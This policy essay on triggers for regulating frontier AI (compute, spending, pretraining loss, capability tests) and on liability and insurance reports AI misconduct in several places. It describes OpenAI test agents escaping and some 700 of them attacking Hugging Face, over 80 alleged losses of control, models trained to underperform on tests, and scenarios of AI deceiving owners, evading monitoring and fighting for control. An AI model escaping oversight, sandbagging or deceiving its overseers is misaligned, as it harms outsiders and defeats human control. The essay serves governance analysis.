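Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In the later stages, called post-training, developers adjust it for particular uses. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding problems and the training process rewards successful attempts.

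When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, pretraining used about 99% of training compute, so it hardly mattered whether the law counted the rest. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put post-training at 10% to 20%, and many expected its share to grow. Legislators also have to decide whether to count the compute that companies use to generate synthetic training data with existing models, to restart failed runs, and to try techniques that turn out not to help.

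Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 on writing synthetic data. The first two add up to 9.5 × 10^25, just under the American threshold, and adding the third brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, just over it. The EU counts all three. California's definition includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning but doesn't mention synthetic data, so the company could argue that the third doesn't count and that it is below the threshold.

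Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that such questions have answers. But different states may answer them differently, and a company near the compute threshold has a reason to choose the accounting method that keeps it below. Regulators would then have to audit training runs just to find out which companies the rules cover.

### Harmless models above the line

Maldonado reports that in February 2025 Grok 3 became the first model to cross 10^26 FLOP, and that the research organization Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford a training run of this size, including those whose models are far from the frontier.

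More compute doesn't guarantee a better model, even among leading companies. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements.

This error seems tolerable under the present state laws. The revenue test keeps small companies out of the heavier duties, and 200 models don't mean 200 new developers, because one company can release many. Complying with the duties also costs little. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that regulators, who have few technical experts, could spend their time on the wrong models. That would be a real problem, though officials can read some reports more closely than others.

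### Capable models below the line

Missing a dangerous model is the more serious problem. If algorithms and data improve so that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that took C operations takes C/g^t after t years. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put g at about six. A capability that first took 10^26 operations would then take:

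- about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year;
- about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years.

The second figure is below even the European threshold. At this rate, setting the line ten times lower buys only about 15 months.

Estimates of g vary. Older research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, the 15 months would become 30. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* says the required compute falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by tenfold or more, which would shorten the 15 months to a year or less. At any of these rates, a fixed threshold is out of date within a few years.

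The American threshold already appears to be out of date, judging by Anthropic's own figures. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as writing that many took "considerably less" and cites a later clarification that the figure includes post-training, so California's broader way of counting wouldn't put these models above the threshold.

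The consequences differ between the laws:

- In the EU, a model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is still covered. A model below 10^25 would escape the presumption, but the Commission could designate it.
- In California, a model at or below 10^26 is not a "frontier model", however capable it is. Anthropic would not have to publish a risk assessment when it released one.
- New York and Illinois now use California's definition, so the result there should be the same.

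Anthropic probably still has duties under the state laws, because a developer qualifies by training one model above the 10^26 threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. But a rival that kept every model just below the threshold could match many of Anthropic's products, earn billions of dollars and have no duties under any of the three laws. It might publish safety reports voluntarily, but it could stop at any time.

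Kaplan (2026) also says, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. This weakens one argument for compute, that it is objective and easy to verify. The company can count the operations it runs, but outsiders evidently can't do so reliably without its records.

### Distillation and thinking time

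Distillation makes the gap wider. A developer has a large model answer many questions and then trains a small model on the answers, so the small one acquires much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. Maldonado lists other techniques with similar results, including pruning, which removes parts of a model that contribute little. If a company distills its own frontier model, the law still covers the company but perhaps not the smaller model, and if an outsider does it, the law may cover neither the outsider nor the smaller model. The March amendments made the states' definitions more uniform but left a known gap that New York's original text had addressed.

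Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before replying and does better on many tasks when it has more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it is disputed whether SB 1047 would have covered o1. The much smaller o1-mini would almost certainly not have been covered, although it beat many frontier models at coding and math.

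Training compute also doesn't reflect how many copies of a system are running. About 700 agents worked together in the July attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's training compute would have been the same if it had run only one.

### Testing for capability

Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The June 2026 executive order already does something similar by using a classified hacking test to choose "covered frontier models". This is the most direct approach, since people are worried about capabilities, and it would cover a distilled model as easily as a large one.

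But good tests are expensive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one for biological weapons in which novices simulate the key steps, some with a model's help and some without. Researchers then measure how much more often the novices with help succeed. A state can't require such a test of every developer just to find out whom its law covers.

Ordinary benchmarks are cheaper, but they stop distinguishing the most capable models as scores rise. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this happening to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A law that defined the frontier as 85% on MMLU would have picked out very few models in 2023 but would be useless for that purpose now.

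This is a smaller problem if the test measures a danger and not a model's rank. If a test shows that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, every model that passes needs safeguards, even if a hundred do. But it is hard to know what to test for. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the dangerous properties of future models are still unclear and disputed, and that finding out about them is one of the main purposes of regulation. A trigger that requires proof of a dangerous capability would bring developers under the law only after somebody had found the danger the law was meant to help uncover. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the test.

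### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large AI developers as entities, as American law commonly does with banks and insurers. The trigger could be a set level of annual spending on AI research or on compute. Once a company crossed it, the duties would apply to its activities as a whole, including how it protects secret algorithms and guards its safety systems against sabotage by insiders.

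This deals with most of the errors described above. A company that spends billions on AI would stay covered if it trained a small but powerful model, distilled an old one or ran its models for longer on each problem. It would also be covered if an accident happened during internal testing, as one did in July. Spending is also fairly easy to check, because companies already keep accounts for investors and tax authorities.

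Frontier companies spend far more on compute than everyone else. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis by Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A spending threshold of, say, $1 billion a year would include Anthropic without any argument about synthetic data and exclude nearly every start-up and university.

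But a fixed dollar figure would also go out of date. A $1 billion threshold would have exempted Anthropic in 2023. If other companies' spending also grew fourfold a year, a company that spends $70 million now would cross that threshold in about two years. Companies could try to move spending to partners or subsidiaries, so the law would have to add up the spending of affiliated firms.

Revenue is even easier to check than training compute, but it is a worse guide to danger. A new company with several billion dollars from investors could train a frontier model before it sold anything, and California would then exempt it from the heavier duties. Revenue shows which companies can afford to comply, which is a good reason to use it to decide how heavy the duties are.

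The main weakness of any company-level trigger is that a small company or a foreign group can work with a model that somebody else built. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws on models and uses still have a role.

### OpenAI's proposal to use pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a new measure, pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Under his proposal, companies would agree not to cross "common limits" until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, but a law could also use pretraining loss as a trigger.

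Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The text consists of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gives the correct token at position i a probability pᵢ, then

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. If it improves to 1/4, the loss falls to about 1.39 and the perplexity to 4.

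Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when algorithms improve, even if the training run is no larger. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) studied OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on a held-out sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A regulator who looked only at the size of training runs could miss a change like this.

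Kaplan welcomed the proposal but gave three objections to basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index, which combines many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. The companies measured loss on different data and the index scores come from different test setups, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

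OpenAI's data support this objection. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. A trigger based on loss would hardly have distinguished the two models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much this matters. He used a linear model to separate the effects of loss and release date in 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a constant loss, models gained 6.9 points a year on an index of capabilities, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov doesn't know whether the result holds for the closed models of the leading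 companies. If it does, a loss threshold would also go out of date, because models would keep getting more capable without reaching it.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily raise a model's loss without weakening the model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing one, however capable it is otherwise, because it gives the correct token a probability of zero. Subtler versions of this trick might be hard to detect. Even honest companies would have trouble comparing results, since their models divide text into tokens differently. Ivanov corrected for this, and an outside evaluator with enough access could do the same.

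The third objection is that a cap on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. This objection applies mainly to a cap, because a reporting trigger would give companies much less reason to change how they train.

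Besides loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also give outside evaluators access to the companies' internal processes. These measures are more closely tied to the danger than loss is, but like other capability tests, they are slower and more expensive.

### Compute as a first filter

| Trigger | Available before training? | Cheap to apply? | Hard to game? |
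|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | No, given distillation and better algorithms |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes | Fairly, but it misses firms with no product yet |
| Company spending on AI | Yes | Yes | Fairly, if the law includes affiliates |
| Capability tests | No | No | Only if outsiders run them well |
| Pretraining loss | As a forecast | Yes within one company, less so across several | No |

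*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as a filter that should lead to further scrutiny, and says there needs to be a way to update it. Defenders of compute thresholds don't claim that compute measures danger precisely. On this view, a large training run is only a reason to examine the model, and any burdensome requirements depend on what the examination finds. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would then have to complete only some paperwork and a test.

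This is a good defense against the complaint that thresholds cover too much. It is especially good for laws like SB 53, which GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes as a way to generate evidence for later policy. A report that finds no danger is still evidence. But the defense doesn't help with dangerous models that the filter misses, because nobody examines them.

Legislators could fix much of this by covering developers that cross either of two thresholds. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that cross both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a company avoids them by staying below either. A law could instead cover any developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI, and then use capability tests to decide which of its models need more than reports. The spending threshold would cover Anthropic however efficiently it trained its next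 model. The extra cost would be small, since few companies spend that much, and such a law would probably pass the tests for a proportionate measure more easily than the present thresholds do.

Even this combination would stop working once a dangerous capability became cheap enough. SB 1047 would have applied only to models whose training cost at least $100 million in compute. If a capability costs that much to train today and efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will cost about $2.8 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. Thousands of organizations could afford that, and neither their compute nor their spending would look unusual.

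## Can liability and insurance make developers pay for the risk?

Liability applies to whoever causes the harm, however little computing power they used. It therefore doesn't require picking out dangerous developers in advance, as a compute or spending threshold does. Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation, and the prospect of paying gives a company a reason to be careful.

Skeptics of regulation often prefer liability because it forbids nothing in advance and leaves the choice of precautions to the developer. If a company finds a cheaper way to isolate its test agents than the one a regulator's checklist would require, it keeps the savings. McGinnis's main worry was that officials would have to guess which research is dangerous, and under liability they don't have to. Thierer's permissionless innovation also relies on the courts.

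Some people who take catastrophic risk seriously also favor liability, most prominently Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) responds to three scholars who see tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil thinks liability should come first because it directly addresses the basic problem, that developers create risks for other people without paying for them.

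Dean Ball, who defended waiting for better evidence, is a critic of central regulation who would reduce liability rather than increase it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government-authorized private bodies certify developers who volunteer for a higher standard of care. In return, the law would protect those developers from tort suits over their customers' misuse of a model.

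### When liability works better than regulation

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He argued that the choice depends on four things:

- **Knowledge.** If companies know more than regulators about the risks and the cost of reducing them, liability is better, because it leaves the decision to the companies.
- **Ability to pay.** If a company could do more harm than it can pay for, liability gives it too little reason to be careful, and regulation is better.
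- **The chance of a lawsuit.** Companies may escape liability if the harm takes decades to appear, affects many people slightly, or is hard to trace. This also favors regulation.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts get involved only after an accident, while regulators have to supervise everyone all the time, so liability is usually cheaper to run.

Shavell concluded that a society often needs both liability and regulation. For everyday AI harms, such as a coding agent that breaks a customer's website, liability looks good on all four of his criteria. The developer understands the product best, can afford to pay, and is easy to identify.

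Liability works less well for catastrophes than for ordinary harms. Developers still know more than regulators about catastrophic risks, although they don't always know much. Relying on liability instead of regulation saves little in administrative costs, because only five to eight companies are at the frontier and supervising them costs little. The main difficulty is that a developer may be unable to pay for the damage.

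### A company that could never pay

If a firm worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of harm, its owners lose at most $1 trillion and other people bear at least nine-tenths of the cost. A party that could not pay in full for the harm it might cause therefore has too little reason to prevent it, which is known as the judgment-proof problem.

A safeguard that costs $500 million and cuts the probability of the harm by 1 in 10,000 is worth $1 billion to society, so the firm ought to buy it. But it is worth only $100 million to the owners, so they probably won't. To justify its cost, the safeguard would have to cut the probability by at least 1 in 20,000 for society, but by at least 1 in 2,000 for the firm.

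Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to sue. The people running the company would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But each of them would lose one life out of about eight billion, so their self-interest reflects only a tiny part of the total loss. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible.

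Cristian Trout, a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is less worried about developers' ability to pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout asks whether the main developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that any company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain in 2025 because they might have needed to raise the money from investors just after a disaster.

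That is reassuring for a $20 billion accident, but not for a much larger one. At the official value of $14.2 million per life, a million American deaths would be a loss of $14.2 trillion, which no company could pay.

### Fault, cause and foreseeability

A company that can pay damages may not have to, because victims usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. In a summary of his proposal, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil explains why this would be difficult. The victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts don't count a decision not to build the system as one. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, a developer that follows usual industry practice could cause a disaster without being liable for it.

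Under strict liability, the person responsible for a harm pays for it however careful they were. Courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Courts could treat the training of unpredictable AI systems the same way, or a state legislature could tell them to.

Even under strict liability, the victim has to prove that the defendant caused the harm. If a terrorist makes a pathogen with a model's help, the developer can argue that the terrorist would have found the same information elsewhere, or that somebody else's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation. Courts often answer the second argument by asking whether the crime was foreseeable. A developer that has published an assessment of this danger can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. Liability may therefore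 give companies a reason to write less candid assessments, which would weaken one of the least expensive safeguards.

Causation is a bigger obstacle when agents from several companies interact and cause damage together. Trout thinks courts would be unlikely to hold developers liable for many such harms, because nobody could tell whose system was responsible. Liability for gradual loss of control would be even harder to establish, since there might be no identifiable accident. Liability works best when one company's system breaks into somebody else's computers and leaves records of what it did.

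Another objection is that developers receive only part of the benefit of what they build. A company that must pay for all the harm from a model but earns only a fraction of its value to patients or scientists may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Drug companies and many others that have to pay for their accidents face the same problem. A government can respond by funding the benefits directly, through research grants for example, but the objection is a good reason not to set damages far above the harm without a clear purpose.

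### Weil's punitive damages

Nobody can collect damages after the worst catastrophes, so Weil wants courts to charge developers for the risk beforehand. When conduct that could have caused such a catastrophe causes a smaller accident, courts would award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the actual harm.

The amount should make the developer's expected payment equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe:

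punitive damages = (probability of the catastrophe × its cost) ÷ probability of the smaller harm

For example, a test of a model might carry a 1 in 100 chance of a harm that the company can pay for and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion per test. The smaller harm occurs once in 100 tests on average, so the company would have to pay $100 billion each time it occurs to cover the expected loss from catastrophe over those 100 tests. If victims won only half their lawsuits, the company would have to pay $200 billion each time it lost.

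The charge would make developers take account of a disaster they could never pay for, without forbidding the tests. But a smaller company couldn't pay $100 billion, so the judgment-proof problem would partly remain. It would remain in full for extinction. If the 1 in 10,000 risk were the death of every American, a loss of $4.9 quadrillion, the damages would be $49 trillion, more than a year of American output. A firm worth $1 trillion could pay the full damages only if the chance of that outcome were below about 1 in 490,000.

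To make this calculation, a judge or jury would also have to estimate the probability of the catastrophe. Skeptics like liability partly because it doesn't require any official to know how dangerous AI is, and this would remove that advantage. An estimate ten times too high would turn a $100 billion award into a $1 trillion award and bankrupt the company in the example.

Existing law is another obstacle. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't happen. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If an accident did $10 million of damage, punitive damages would usually be limited to $90 million under that guideline, about a thousandth of what the formula requires. Weil thinks legislatures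 are more likely than courts to make the changes, but legislation would have to meet constitutional limits too.

### What if there are no near misses?

Weil's remedy depends on smaller accidents that resemble the catastrophe and happen more often. In the comments on his summary, he concedes that it wouldn't work very well if developers expected such accidents to be rare. If a model behaved perfectly until it could take control, courts would have no earlier accident to punish.

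Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents that cost them money without reducing the larger risk. For example, a company could train a model to stop making small, obvious attempts to evade control, but the model might still make a serious attempt if it was likely to succeed. The company's legal bills would fall, but the small attempts would no longer warn people of the larger danger. Weil recognizes this problem and would allow the extra damages only when the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of the catastrophe. The amount would depend heavily on how closely the two are connected. This restriction is sensible, but it would give courts another difficult technical question to decide.

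The economist Robin Hanson is more confident that near misses will occur. His proposal in *Foom Liability* concerns "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Many things have to go wrong for this to happen, so Hanson expects many more cases in which only some of them do. For example, the AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or break free but be unable to do much damage. If owners have to pay more the closer they come to disaster, they will also try harder to avoid the disaster itself.

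He would make liability strict, require insurance, and set damages by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm the victims suffered, and M is a fixed amount that keeps the damages substantial even when the harm is small. F is a number greater than 1, and N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself;
- it was acting as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
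- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole property from others.

Hanson does not give values for M and F. With invented values of $100 million for M and 3 for F, the owner would owe $110 million for an accident that did $10 million of harm if none of the conditions contributed, $26.7 billion if five did, and $722 billion if all eight did.

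With this formula, courts wouldn't have to estimate the probability of extinction, but legislators would have to choose M and F without much evidence. Each condition also triples the bill in this example, so a dispute over whether an agent's deception was "intentional" could be worth tens of billions of dollars. Ordinary frontier agents already meet two of the conditions, because they act as agents and do a wide range of tasks. If both contributed to an ordinary accident, the bill would be nine times as high as if neither had, though Hanson wasn't worried about ordinary accidents.

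Hanson wanted a policy that people with very different estimates of the risk could accept, because it does a lot if the danger is real and imposes little burden if it isn't. He had some success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, said he could see the proposal helping if governments enforced it worldwide. In a LessWrong post also titled *Foom Liability*, the author at first thought such liability would amount to a near-total ban, but after more thought supported requiring the most ambitious labs to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, as a modest improvement on a pause.

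### California's suit against OpenAI

A court may soon consider some of these questions. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that harms or endangers the public. It wants OpenAI to operate more safely, whereas the nonprofits that had sued a few days earlier wanted to halt frontier development.

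Foreseeability is central to the case. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. He also cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence against the company. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

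If the court accepts Bonta's argument, other developers will find it harder to describe a breakout during testing as a freak event. But the case is a limited test of Weil's ideas, because the title of the complaint lists civil penalties and court orders, not damages, and no part of Weil's formula is at issue. Penalties under the unfair competition law can reach $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how many violations the court counts, not on the chance of a catastrophe. Counting one violation for each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack would allow penalties of up to $1.75 million, while counting one for each of ten million misled users would allow up to $25 billion.

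Making a company give up its profits is also a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because one that loses its gains only when a regulator catches it still comes out ahead on average.

The complaint does contain useful evidence about near misses. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, warnings are common for this kind of failure, as Hanson expected, and each one could carry a much smaller charge. An expected loss of $1 billion spread over 80 incidents comes to $12.5 million each. Many of the incidents may have injured nobody outside the company, so there would be no victim who could sue. One advantage of leaving some of this work to attorneys general is that a state can sometimes act when no private victim would.

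Florida is suing OpenAI under a different theory, with claims of negligence and strict liability as well as public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The case concerns ChatGPT's alleged role in a mass shooting and its alleged danger to children, not loss of control. A ruling on strict liability could still affect other AI cases, although a rule for a defective chatbot might not cover a company's internal experiments.

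### What compulsory insurance adds

Insurance can make a company face costs that it couldn't pay itself. Suppose a startup has $100 million in assets and a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm. Without insurance, its owners expect to lose $1 million a year, so a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $500,000 a year to them. If the law makes the startup insure against the full $2 billion, the premium will be at least $20 million a year. An insurer that can see the safeguard working could lower the premium by $10 million, which would make the safeguard worth about $10 million a year to the owners.

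The law has to make insurance compulsory, because a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy cover against damages it would never pay anyway. It also has to make the company liable, because a developer that can't lose a lawsuit has nothing to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticized a draft report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause.

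Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance for both training and releasing a model, with coverage that rises with the model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could proceed only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford. This would help when a developer's managers are too optimistic, because a more cautious party would also have to agree. But it would also be a licensing system run by insurers, so liability would lose its appeal to skeptics who like it because it forbids nothing in advance. They may still prefer an insurer to an agency, because an insurer has a financial reason to approve safe projects as well as to refuse dangerous ones.

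*Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on American liability law and insurance markets, recommends a similar combination of strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and wider punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure.

### When insurers make an industry safer

Insurance can also make people more careless, since the insurer will pay for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

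Insurers can encourage customers to reduce risk by making them pay part of each loss, charging riskier customers more, inspecting operations, refusing cover to companies without certain safeguards, and rejecting claims that result from gross negligence. Many cyber insurers require customers to use multi-factor authentication. Car insurers funded crash research and lobbied for compulsory airbags. One study that Trout cites found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer.

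Insurers can also reduce a customer's liability without reducing the harm. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging information about a breach, and some employment insurers concentrate on teaching companies how to avoid lawsuits. Trout thinks strict liability makes this less likely, because a company that has to pay regardless of fault gains less from clever lawyering.

Studies of pollution insurance are probably the most relevant evidence. For frequent, minor pollution, insurance seems to have had little benefit or made things worse. For rare and serious accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, it appears to have reduced harm. Trout gives several reasons why insurers might do better with rare disasters. Managers often stay in a job for only a few years and can ignore a disaster that probably won't happen before they leave, but a premium makes them pay for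 the risk now. Insurers also can't wait to see how many claims arrive if a single claim could ruin them.

According to Trout, insurers work hardest at preventing losses when they sell a few very large policies, specialize in one industry, and don't have to worry that a competitor will benefit from their research. Mutual insurers, which their customers own, have an especially good record.

Frontier AI fits some of this description. It has only a few developers, the possible losses are large, and an accident like the one in July injures outsiders who never chose the risk. But Trout acknowledges that insurers struggle with deliberate misuse, with harms that take decades to appear, and with dangers nobody has thought of. Insurers who had priced hurricanes for decades were unprepared for the attacks of September 11, 2001, and for the business closures during the pandemic. Insurers may therefore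 do more about agents escaping from tests than about biological weapons, even though the weapons could kill far more people.

The details of a legal requirement would matter a great deal. Trout compares two designs:

| | Weak requirement | Strong requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and users of AI | A few frontier developers |
| For what | A wide range of harms, many of them small | Named catastrophic risks |
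| How much | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers must cover attacks on infrastructure and weapons of mass destruction |
| Which insurers | Any, including a developer's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers independent of the developer |

Trout expects the weak version to achieve almost nothing, because insurers would exclude the worst risks and the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries that have no reason to challenge them. The strong version seems better, but even $2 billion is one five-thousandth of a $10 trillion loss, so the premium alone would do little to reduce that risk. The benefit would have to come from inspectors finding problems that could also lead to much larger disasters.

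Trout's employer would probably benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though it did not fund the research. The case for the strong version also rests mostly on theory and evidence from other industries, since nobody has tried it with frontier AI.

### What insurers offered and excluded

By late 2025, businesses had some insurance against everyday AI failures. Their existing policies for professional errors, general liability and cyberattacks mostly didn't mention AI, and brokers generally expected those policies to cover problems such as a chatbot's false statements.

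Insurers were starting to retreat from that position. More of them were writing AI exclusions, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. An exclusion can do some good if it forces a company to buy a separate policy from an insurer that has examined its systems, but if nobody sells that policy, the company goes without cover.

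Trout reports that the economy is "largely uninsured" against catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and that existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million would be less than a third of the property-damage threshold in SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

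Insurers told Trout that a few companies might sell catastrophe cover of a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5%. Trout expects nobody would offer cover above about $500 million without government pressure.

At an annual premium of 10% of coverage, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or $1.6 billion for eight developers. Not all of that is a cost to society, because some would eventually go to victims, and a mutual insurer would return any surplus to its members. But if insurers charge that much only because they know so little about the risk, a careful developer might pay nearly as much as a reckless one, and the premium would do little to reward safety. Trout replies that a crude premium based on the size of a company's operations could still discourage the company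 from expanding too fast, and that insurers can require particular safeguards even when they can't price them.

### The nuclear precedent

The nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers wouldn't cover reactors and companies were reluctant to build them without cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combined $60 million of private insurance with $500 million from the government and capped liability for an accident at the total.

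Congress later replaced most of the government's share with an industry pool. The system now has three layers:

1. The operator of a large reactor buys $500 million of private liability insurance for each site.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this adds nearly $16 billion.
3. Above the total of roughly $16 billion, the industry owes nothing more. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but victims have no guarantee of receiving it.

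The private insurance comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurers that covers only nuclear risks. It is one of Trout's best examples of an insurer that acts like a regulator, because it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly, and bases premiums partly on the results. The second layer also gives every operator a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country.

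The nuclear insurance pool is a useful model for AI, but it doesn't show that insurance can replace regulation. American reactors also need licenses from a strict federal agency, so it is hard to know how much of their safety record is due to insurers. With eight developers in the pool instead of 95 reactors, each developer would have to promise about $2 billion to raise the same $16 billion. The largest could afford it, but a newcomer might not, and leading companies that ran an insurance mutual could be tempted to keep newcomers out.

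### Does a state backstop subsidize the risk?

If private insurers won't cover the largest losses, the government could promise to pay for them. Critics of the Price-Anderson Act have long called its cap on the nuclear industry's liability a subsidy. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $100 billion, the expected loss is $1 million a year, but the industry is liable for only about $160,000 of it. The public bears the other $840,000 without charging the industry for it.

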